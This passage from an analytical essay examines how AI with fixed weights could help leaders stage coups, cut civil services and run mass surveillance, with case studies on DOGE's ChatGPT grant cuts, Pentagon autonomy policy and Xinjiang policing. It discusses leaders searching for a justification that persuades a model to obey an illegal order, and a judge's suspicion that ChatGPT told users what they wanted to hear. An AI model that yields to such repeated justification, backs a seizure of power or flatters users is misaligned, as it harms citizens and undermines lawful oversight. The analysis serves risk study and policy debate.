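AI might also affect what soldiers expect without replacing any of them. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most personnel in a partly automated military take advice from the same AI system. A few officers gain control of the system and use it to tell everyone that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. No serious opposition appears. These messages would influence the beliefs that Singh thinks decide coups, and a fixed-weight model could send them. But the plan would work only if soldiers trusted the system more than what a friend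 in another regiment told them by phone.

### Twenty commanders and twenty copies

Refusals have checked rulers even when someone else carried out the order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An obedient AI system in Richardson's place would have fired the prosecutor, with no resignations to alert the public.

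Suppose a plan involves 20 commanders, and each would agree with probability 0.8 whatever the others did. The chance that all of them agree is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. On average, four would refuse. If the plan can work with any 16 of the 20, the chance of enough support rises to about 63 per cent. The chance is as low as 1 per cent only if the plan needs everybody, which it often does at the planning stage, when a single officer who refuses can also warn the government.

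If 20 copies of one model replaced the commanders, and that model had an 80 per cent chance of going along with the order, the chance that all 20 agree would be close to 80 per cent. The copies have the same weights, so they tend to give the same answer when they receive the same order and the same information.

Both figures are limiting cases. Human commanders watch one another and don't decide independently, so the real chance that they all comply lies somewhere between 1 and 80 per cent. If they all follow the most senior general, it may be close to 80. The copies do not match perfectly either, because the software picks each word with some randomness and each copy may see different circumstances. Still, replacing people with copies removes most of the individual refusals that make a conspiracy risky.

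Using different models can restore some of this protection. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers. If four suppliers each provided five of the 20 systems, and each supplier's model independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would fall to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they would probably all agree more often than this.

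The 20 copies can also all refuse, if the developers build the model to refuse orders of this kind and it does so reliably. A human army cannot guarantee this, because the leader may find a weak or ambitious officer who will obey. Davidson and colleagues therefore want military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal. They acknowledge that armies may resist the idea, because today's military systems follow instructions and leave legal judgement to their operators, and many people would be uneasy about a weapon that decides for itself which orders are lawful.

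A model with fixed weights and no notes treats every request as the first, so a leader can keep trying new justifications for an order it has refused. A human officer who has refused once remembers it, grows suspicious and may tell somebody. If each justification had a 5 per cent chance of persuading the model, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Davidson and colleagues worry that a leader with access to powerful AI could search for a justification in this way, perhaps finding a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. The obvious remedy is to record every request and have somebody outside the leader's control read the record, since 50 attempts to justify an illegal order would be hard to explain.

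### A short seizure and a long occupation

The ability to learn on the job would help machines little in a power grab that is over in a day. People would make the plan, and the machines would only have to do tasks they were already trained for, before anyone had time to study them.

A coup is probably unlike anything covered by the machines' training. Davidson and colleagues think armies are more likely to deploy systems with no training on coups than systems built to support one, so it may be unclear beforehand what the machines will do. This uncertainty protects the government, because a plotter cannot count on them. Fixed weights reduce the uncertainty, because the model an engineer tests in March is the same model in June. A plotter with access to it could learn how it behaves at less risk than by sounding out a colonel. An auditor can also test the model, and so find out before a plotter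 does whether it would support a coup.

The sceptics' doubt applies most to holding a city for months, because opponents would have time to change tactics while a fixed-weight system repeated its mistakes until the next update.

Armies are already organising to supply such updates. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that British companies would use battlefield data from Ukraine to develop AI-powered drones. According to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the mission of the planned American command for autonomous weapons includes building unmanned forces cheaply and quickly "to operationalize adaptation". In both cases, engineers adapt the weapons between versions, using data and factories. A ruler who relied on this would still depend on the engineers, who might refuse to help him.

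European Union countries have more than 300 police officers for every 100,000 residents, so a city of a million people has over 3,000 in ordinary times. That is more than fifty times the force that deposed Soglo, not counting the officials who collect taxes and keep the hospitals open.

But a new ruler may not have to replace soldiers, police and officials. Successful plotters usually keep most of the army, police and civil service, whose members go back to work once they believe the new government will last. An automated force might only have to do their work for the weeks until then. The AI's inability to learn on the job therefore protects people best when resistance lasts long enough to make officials doubt that the ruler will survive.

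Davidson and colleagues also note that AI systems will by default have much less context than people and be easier to fool. Operators could feed them false information about recent events or train them on false claims. Suppose a general tells an automated unit that parliament has voted for emergency rule. A human captain can call his wife, check the news or notice members of parliament shouting outside the building. The automated unit has only its input, which in this case the general controls.

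This makes a law-abiding model much less reassuring, because it may apply the right rule to false information. Learning on the job would not solve the problem by itself, since a system that learned from the general's messages would learn his version of events. Direct access to court rulings and parliamentary records would help more. The weakness can also hurt the ruler, because his opponents could try to deceive his machines.

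### What armies and police have automated

The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition excludes remotely piloted drones, even if software helps them navigate, and systems that recommend targets to an operator who decides whether to fire.

Some weapons now come close to the Red Cross definition or meet it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A New York Times investigation, described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, found that operators steered the drone to the station and AI then chose the specific target, apparently propane tanks. Investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer from the wreckage. The software made the final targeting decision in place of a pilot, but people still launched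 the drone and chose the location.

AI has replaced more human work in finding targets. The American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article relaying the Washington Post. Analysts would once have done much of that work, and some might have objected to a particular target. The figure does not show how many people checked the list or carried out the strikes.

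The United States is reorganising its forces to use many more such systems. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put the military's drone programmes under one four-star commander. Vincent reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

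For now the command "remains a concept", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The law firm thinks the department means to fit autonomous systems into the existing services, not replace those services. The National Law Review's copy of the briefing lists equipment the Army wants to field faster by the 2028 fiscal year, including autonomous combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, along with more careers for soldiers who specialise in robots. The Army does not seem about to do without people. But if one commander comes to control most of the drones, fewer officers will be in a position to refuse orders, whether or not the drones can learn. The president would have to notify Congress within 60 days of creating the command, and the Senate would have to confirm its commander.

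There are too few people to check these systems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three did not know whether anybody would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. Monitoring matters for a fixed-weight model, which cannot detect that it has gone out of date. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

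Police forces are further from replacing their staff, since an arrest still takes officers. The US Department of Homeland Security bars its agencies from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches or seizures. However, its revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including its bans, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer must consult others and document the reasons, but a rule that keeps people in the process is weaker protection when one official can suspend it.

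### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Commanders must also use the weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The revision added a decision flowchart that officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

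In June 2026 President Trump ordered the rule updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also replaced the previous administration's policy on AI in national security. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and no new version seems to have been published by early December. Until one is, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rule.

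The memorandum asks for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, operates lawfully, and respects the chain of command. It holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, reports that the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and that many people read this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz add that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for how the armed forces use AI.

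Other constraints are under negotiation. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. At the United Nations in September, American and Russian delegates got several safeguards removed from draft international rules that were only advisory. One of these safeguards required a person to verify any target chosen by AI before a strike.

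A president could use the American memorandum to prevent singular loyalty or to bring it about. It defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", so it gives nobody a right to order a coup. But it does not specify what an AI system should do when the person at the top gives an order that a court would find illegal. The robots in Davidson and colleagues' military setting obey illegal orders because of the same gap.

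## AI in the 2025 cuts to the United States federal government

In 2025 President Trump's administration wanted a much smaller federal workforce, and it paid employees to resign. Nixon, by contrast, had suffered lasting damage when his attorney general resigned rather than dismiss a prosecutor. In January the Trump administration set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk ran at first, to help cut the workforce. Small DOGE teams went into agencies to cut staff, contracts and grants, and some used ordinary commercial language models with fixed weights. This is the clearest real case so far of leaders using such models while shrinking a government.

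DOGE used AI models to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel and to generate reasons for cancelling them. There is little evidence that the models took over the work of the employees who left.

### How people left

The Government Accountability Office asked the 24 largest agencies for staffing records and got full figures from 22. According to its *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), their combined civilian workforce fell 11.3 per cent, from 2,268,585 at the end of 2024 to 2,012,614 in early January 2026. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined. Officially, most departures were voluntary, with 83 per cent of leavers retiring or resigning. These include about 129,000 who accepted "deferred resignation", which gave them several months' paid leave in return for going. Formal layoffs account for only 2 per cent of departures.

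The decline then slowed. OPM's *Workforce Changes* (2026), the official count by the government's personnel office, shows 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than when Trump took office, though some of the defence department's data is missing. A Washington Post analysis, reported in The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Historic Exodus Under Trump Revealed* (2026), found a loss of 255,000 by June, and Moynihan (2026), in *Trauma, Not Dignity*, puts the loss at about 280,000 by August.

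Choosing these people did not require a language model. Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, points out that the resignation offer did not distinguish good performers from bad. He thinks that many of those who took it were coerced, and that the government spent over $10 billion paying people not to work. DOGE also dismissed more than 24,000 probationary employees in its first two months, according to court documents cited by Fortune and relayed in UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965* (2026). Agencies can identify probationary employees from a date in their personnel files. GAO counts only about 6,700 such dismissals for the whole year, probably in part because two judges ordered agencies to take people back before higher courts suspended the orders.

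The cuts were also uneven. The Department of Education lost 45.6 per cent of its staff and the Treasury 26.1 per cent, but the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost 0.9 per cent. The hiring freeze exempted immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and Homeland Security took on 25,728 people during the year. The administration hired officers where it wanted more arrests. This fits the sceptics' view that AI cannot yet do such work, and it means the administration still depended on people to use force.

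### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans. Its contractors' work ranges from analysing blood to maintaining equipment. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA said it had 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE with no experience in health care or government, was given the job of sorting them. ProPublica (2025), a non-profit newsroom that obtained his code, reports that he started on 17 March, used AI to write some of the code, and had a working tool the next day.

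The tool used only the first 10,000 characters of a contract, roughly 2,500 words. An OpenAI model extracted details such as the contract number and total value from this opening. It then reread the opening with a list of criteria and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The criteria included whether the contract directly supported patient care, whether VA staff could do the work themselves, and whether it concerned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They did not define DEI or explain how a hospital works. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

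The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts and made serious mistakes. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had failed to extract any details and marked every field "not found". It flagged more than 500 contracts because it judged that VA employees could easily take over the work, though the VA was under a hiring freeze.

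The model had no information about the place where it was being used, which is the kind of problem Patel describes. But most of these errors had easier fixes than learning on the job. Correct contract values were available in a public database, and OpenAI had models that could process more than fifty times as much text.

People did correct the tool, by adding to its written instructions. Lavingia guessed that one set of additions came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the script was not aggressive enough. ProPublica reviewed the instructions and found that the only clarifications addressing past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. None exempted things like internet service. If the model could have learned from its users, it would have learned to flag more contracts, much as the Dutch risk model adopted the tax administration's idea of an incorrect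 application.

People made the final decisions, but it is hard to say who they were. Lavingia said he handed his list to VA employees and that no contract ended without human review. The VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff, and its staff corrected the false contract values. But many employees told ProPublica they could not tell who made the final choice. Even before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to keep a contract sometimes had only a few hours to reply, and one email limited their replies to 255 characters.

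His tool's effect on the outcome is equally unclear. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the flagged list. One of those was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. ProPublica reports that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts and found the VA's lists incomplete and inaccurate. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and DOGE's use of AI.

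The tool saved labour. At 15 minutes per contract, officials would have needed 19,000 hours to review 76,000 contracts, which is about a month of full-time work for 113 people. The VA had more than 450,000 employees and could have assigned 113 of them to the review, but they would have known what the contracts were for, and some would have argued for keeping them.

### The humanities grants

The best-documented use of AI in the cuts was at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research in subjects such as history and literature. Grant holders sued, and in its ruling the federal court for the Southern District of New York (2026) reconstructed the process from sworn testimony, emails and spreadsheets.

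The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) began reviewing its grants without AI. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology", so NEH staff rated every grant awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or no connection with these subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or with grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words including "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

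Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that NEH staff had rated as unconnected. He gave it each short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that it concerned Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

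Judge McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had worked out what its users wanted to hear. That is possible, but the words "at all" in the question and the missing definition may be enough to explain the answers. A newer model with better judgement might have rejected the plastics example, but the question's wording would still have encouraged it to find a connection.

The spreadsheet of answers has about 1,160 rows. Someone who spent a minute on each description would have finished in 19 hours, so AI saved the two men only a few days of reading. The answers were useful mainly because they gave DOGE a written reason, for each grant, to contradict NEH's own staff, who had judged these grants unrelated to the President's orders. DOGE did not have to persuade anyone who knew the subject.

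Even those reasons had little effect on which grants were kept. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and kept only about 40 awarded under Biden, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Einstein. Canceling every Biden-era grant except those for the papers of famous men would have produced nearly the same result. The court also found that DOGE ended some grants it had never marked as DEI, only because they dated from the previous administration.

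A separate case at the University of California supports this. The university's lawyers say that the NEH and the National Science Foundation chose which of its grants to end by searching for words such as "diversity" and "climate change", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Keyword search, a decades-old technique, was enough to choose the grants.

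### Regulations, claims and chatbots

DOGE also had larger plans for AI. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a DOGE presentation on a tool that would review about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law did not require, which DOGE expected to be around half. The presentation claimed that the tool had already reached decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. These figures are DOGE's own. Even after the tool marks a regulation for removal, an agency normally still has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court will accept. A model can draft the reasons quickly, but given the humanities case, an agency would be unwise to rely on them without reading them.

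Staff who stayed also got chatbots. In March 2025, according to Wired, DOGE gave one called GSAi to about 1,500 employees of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The agency's workforce fell from 13,391 in December 2024 to 8,467 in January 2026, according to GAO, and part of that fall may have come before the chatbot. GSAi drafts emails and summarises documents, which may have helped the remaining staff cope, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it helped, and the agency would have cut staff without it.

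The closest thing to a plan for replacing officials with AI was for deciding disability claims at the VA. In March 2025 DOGE officials proposed consolidating the department that decides these claims by relying more on AI. A senior VA official wrote to DOGE that the VA received over two million claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one. In a small pilot, 3 per cent of recent claims had been processed in under 30 days. He wanted to reach 30 per cent and then go further, until only the most complex claims took more than a few days.

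This is the housing office's division of work on a national scale, with software closing the simple cases and people handling the exceptions. But 3 per cent is far below the 95 per cent in the example of the 200 clerks, and the official was counting quick decisions, which may still have involved a person.

### Authority, access and refusal

DOGE needed little capability from its models. An outdated model was enough at the VA, and a short question to a commercial chatbot was enough at the NEH. The teams did need access to the agencies' records and people who would treat their lists as instructions. Lavingia spent his first week downloading VA contracts to his laptop. Fox and Cavanaugh had the NEH staff's ratings the day after they first met with the agency's leaders. With similar access to files on citizens, officials could also track individuals.

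By law the NEH's chairperson makes the final decision on grants, and Congress never gave DOGE the power to end them. On 1 April the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no link to DEI, but he conceded in the same email that it was "your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald had let them use his name, but did not know that ChatGPT had produced many of the reasons for the terminations.

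Resistance inside the agency therefore delayed the notices by about three weeks, from the first meeting on 12 March to the start of April. Cavanaugh said that DOGE worked fast partly to stop government employees "dragging their feet". Fox also told McDonald that there was pressure "from the top", which Cavanaugh said was only a tactic. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders could replace reluctant officials with obedient AI. Here DOGE kept the reluctant official in his post but bypassed him and used his name, and because it used AI, it did not need his staff's agreement.

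Resignations did even less to slow the cuts, because each one shrank the workforce, as the administration wanted. They put more pressure on the government where it still wants the work done. Moynihan describes a federal prosecutor who publicly accused her politically appointed superior of pushing a case against protesters over her objections. The case collapsed, a judge admonished the office, and she resigned under protest. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, finds in the personnel data that government attorneys are quitting at nearly twice the highest rate before 2025. The government may therefore bring fewer cases, including fewer bad ones, but the data do not show why any individual left or what happened to the cases.

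Courts and Congress had more effect, but they acted late. In September 2025 a judge in California ruled that the personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to dismiss probationary staff, and the government appealed. The Supreme Court lifted another judge's pause on layoffs at about 20 agencies. In November Congress barred layoffs until 30 January 2026 and cancelled those that agencies had begun since 1 October. These interventions affected dismissals and layoffs, but the great majority of people who left had resigned or retired. Moynihan adds that nobody ever established whether the deferred resignation scheme was legal.

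On 7 May 2026, thirteen months after the notices, Judge McMahon ruled that the terminations of humanities grants were unconstitutional and beyond DOGE's powers. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, and she replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as PBS reports. Her reply matters wherever a leader might blame a machine for a decision. But her order did not require immediate payment of the grants, and she had already dismissed the claims over closed programmes and lost staff. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear the University of California case. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* reports that this lets about $59 million in grants continue for now, compared with the $110 billion in grants and contracts that DOGE claimed to have cancelled.

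Fox's use of AI made the court's work easier by leaving a written record. The government at first handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, it handed over about 3,700 more, including Fox's question and every answer ChatGPT had given. If Fox had made up the reasons himself, the judge would have had only his memory to go on. A leader's use of AI can therefore help an institution that can demand such records, but here it took a lawsuit and a court order to get them.

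Narayanan, Kapoor and Jedlička can fairly cite these rulings as examples of institutions doing their job. But DOGE ended the grants in three weeks and closed in November 2025, half a year before the court ruled that DOGE had never had the power to end them.

### Whether the government needed the people who left

The argument that people lose their leverage depends on institutions no longer needing them. Times Leader's *It can be done*, an editorial praising the cuts, argues that the federal government never needed many of the employees it lost, since its workforce shrank by more than a tenth and most readers probably did not notice. If that is right, the cuts removed surplus staff, and AI did not need to take over their work.

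The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* argues that missing personnel data made it impossible in 2025 to judge how the cuts affected agencies' work. Damage from losing a tax auditor or food inspector can also take years to appear. The paper adds that the administration had cut nearly 10 per cent of staff by November, although its own budget had proposed cutting about 6 per cent.

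The government has since replaced some of those who left. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an analysis that OPM disputes, countering that by the same analysis about 85 per cent of those who left were not replaced. The two claims are compatible, since 20,600 is about 15 per cent of the 141,084 people who took the offer. GAO could not tell how many of the year's new employees had returned to agencies they had left.

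Some of the government's recruiting suggests that it regrets the cuts. In November 2026 the transportation secretary told students, "We are begging people to come", and his department had by then hired more than 2,000 air traffic controllers. The government also wants 1,000 engineers and specialists to bring AI into its agencies. Both facts fit Patel's expectation that organisations will find they still need people, and the search for engineers and specialists suggests that federal AI is not yet ready to run without people.

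Other posts have stayed empty. Haddad calculates that the VA hired six claims examiners between January and August 2026, when it would usually hire about a thousand, and that about 2,600 examiners have left since January 2025. The IRS hired one revenue agent, compared with the usual 370 or so.

The VA examiners are the group to watch, because their department planned to give more of their work to software. If the VA decides claims as quickly and accurately as before with far fewer examiners, that would be strong evidence that fixed-weight AI or simpler automation had taken over part of a skilled official's job. If waiting times grow well beyond 130 days, that would suggest that the examiners who left had been doing work that nothing has replaced. The VA might also decide claims faster but get more of them wrong, which the average waiting time would not show.

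## Mass surveillance with fixed perception and language models

Governments have long been able to watch a few people closely, but they could not hire enough staff for mass surveillance, the routine monitoring of a whole population. Software that replaces a VA claims examiner has to do the job about as well as the examiner did. But officials never listened to most phone calls, so software that understands them poorly still gives the police more information than they had before.

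### From a recording to a visit from the police

Suppose tenants in the district the mayor is punishing plan a protest, and the police want to know who is organising it. They start with camera footage of the square where the tenants meet and the calls and messages that phone companies store. Machines have collected such records cheaply for decades.

Software then identifies the people in the recordings. A face recogniser is a trained network that turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, and photos of the same person give similar lists. The police run it once on every identity photo and store the results. When a camera records a face, the software computes a new list and looks for the closest stored one. Officers used to compare faces by eye. Software can recognise voices in much the same way.

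If people in a country make 5 million ten-minute calls a day, listening to them all takes about 833,000 hours, the work of about 104,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Speech software can turn the calls into text, and a language model can translate the text where needed and summarise it.

The police also need to link each name to an address, a car, an employer and relatives. Clerks once did this by searching separate archives, where the same person might appear under different spellings. Ordinary software can match records by identity number, and a language model can extract names and addresses from old reports written as free text.

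Somebody then has to pick out the few people worth attention. A simple rule might flag anyone who visited the square twice. A language model can also flag a message about bringing banners on Saturday, which a search for the word "protest" would miss. Finally, someone reviews the flag, and officers visit, stop or arrest the person flagged.

Staff numbers once limited recognising, transcribing, translating, linking and reading, and fixed-weight models ease all of these limits. They ease the limit on reviewing flags only if the police let the software check its own, and they do little for the last stage, which still requires officers.

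### Ten wrong flags for every right one

Suppose the police in a country of 10 million people are looking for 1,000 of them. Their system flags 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It catches 990 targets, but it also flags 0.001 × 9,999,000, or 9,999, people the police are not looking for. Only 9 per cent of the 10,989 flags are right. The system is very accurate by ordinary standards, but targets are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones.

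At 20 minutes per flag, human review takes about 3,660 hours, a month's work for 23 people. Twenty minutes may be enough to see that a camera confused two faces, but rarely to decide whether a man is organising a protest. If each flag needs a full day's inquiry, the same list would keep about 550 people busy for a month, and the software may produce a new list long before they finish. A state that cares about accuracy therefore still needs many reviewers, but far fewer than it would without the system, since spending 20 minutes on every resident would take 3.3 million hours.

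A state that only wants to frighten people can skip the review. It could bar all 10,989 people from buying train tickets, which would hit nearly every target and show 10,000 other families that the state is watching. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites a warning that language models could make it cheaper to sort people by political dissent, and that people who believe the state is monitoring them censor themselves. If the police punish people almost at random, keeping quiet no longer protects anyone, and some will see less reason to do it. But a government can punish many people by mistake before this weakens the intimidation.

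Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) reports that police in Urumqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018. They were checking for 50,000 files that they considered violent or terrorist. Human Rights Watch, a campaign organisation, found matches on about 1,400 phones (0.12 per cent). According to China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation*, 57 per cent of the matching files appeared to be common religious material, such as readings from the Quran. Most of these false alarms came from the list itself, so a better model would have found the same files.

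### The policing app in Xinjiang

From late 2016 the Chinese government detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. Its police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help choose whom to detain. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes what a security company found when it reverse-engineered a copy of the platform's phone app from November 2017.

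The app prompted officials to record details down to the colour of a person's car and their height in centimetres. It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It also treated it as suspicious to use more electricity than normal or to often avoid the front door. Much of the platform seemed to consist of simple rules. For example, the app prompted officers to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not log in, so it could not tell how much the central system relied on anything more advanced. But the part it could examine was even less adaptable than a fixed-weight model.

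These rules created a lot of work. The authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch families since 2014, roughly one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. They also recruited nearly 100,000 officers to go door to door collecting names, fingerprints and face scans, according to the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). One official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from trying to keep up with the platform. Xinjiang is therefore poor evidence that surveillance technology lets a state do without people.

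The Xinjiang case is evidence about what happens to human review when accuracy is not the aim. Kang reports that the surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of 2017 and that the authorities detained most of them. Officials questioned people and calculated risk scores, but they also had arrest quotas. A former officer who checked identity cards found that cameras often misidentified people. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the regional government, said officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and often obeyed out of fear. He said the authorities would rather seize thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal. The Xinjiang government denies large-scale abuses and says it uses the technology against terrorism and crime.

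The platform also monitored the people who ran it. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and during the campaign the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. Kang describes a young police officer who had sent many people to the camps before the system flagged him too. A civil servant called to the arrest was too frightened to object. The state needed hundreds of thousands of helpers in Xinjiang, but each of them could see what might happen if they refused. This weakens the sceptics' argument that people keep their leverage as long as rulers need them, because leverage also depends on being able to refuse together, and surveillance makes that harder even when it saves no labour.

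Less is known about the platform since 2019. In a 2020 follow-up, Human Rights Watch found that officials had given reasons such as being "born after the 1980s" for detaining people, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the American research group C4ADS, describes the platform as still in use. The group's summary of regional government documents from 2024 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026) adds that signs of a person's ethnicity can trigger an alert, and that a vocational school bought equipment in 2024 to track its students' meals and movements in real time.

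Collecting the data may now take fewer people. A researcher who writes as NetAskari says in *Smart policing with Chinese characters* that Chinese police databases used to have problems because many regional officers did not know how to enter data properly, and that automatic feeds from apps and sensors have since made surveillance much denser. In May 2026 the German broadcaster DW described an unsecured police dashboard that NetAskari had found. The dashboard tracked foreigners through sources such as train seats and facial recognition at ski resorts, according to Annahar's *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (2026).

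### Face recognition and protest in Chinese cities

These accounts show how surveillance works, but not whether it reduces protest. Police buy more technology where they expect trouble, so the places with the most cameras might also have the most protests, even if the cameras reduce them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used the weather to get around this problem.

"AI-tocracy" counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in news reports from China between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly 3 million government contracts for face-recognition purchases by police and other security agencies. It found that these agencies bought more in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

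To see whether the purchases worked, the economists looked for weather that makes unrest more or less likely. Thunder, for instance, helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest on a day when other parts of China did. Since the police cannot choose the weather, the economists could test whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already owned more face recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that recognising people mattered more than filming them.

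Beraja and colleagues also found that face recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no significant effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects richer or better-run local governments. But the estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise: the standard error in their simplest version is consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about half, although some versions with more controls are more precise. Police who buy more face recognition may also do other things that discourage protest, and the data do not show whether police arrested organisers or only scared people. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

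A year after buying face recognition technology, police forces hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is among the best evidence that AI with fixed weights has already taken over some of the work of controlling a population. Face recognition systems of that period did not learn on the job, and the data end before governments could buy language models like today's.

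### Language models in American immigration enforcement

The clearest public record of language models in surveillance comes from the United States, partly because federal agencies must by law publish lists of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security's list of January 2026 has more than 200 entries, nearly 37 per cent more than it had six months earlier. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that much of the growth came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

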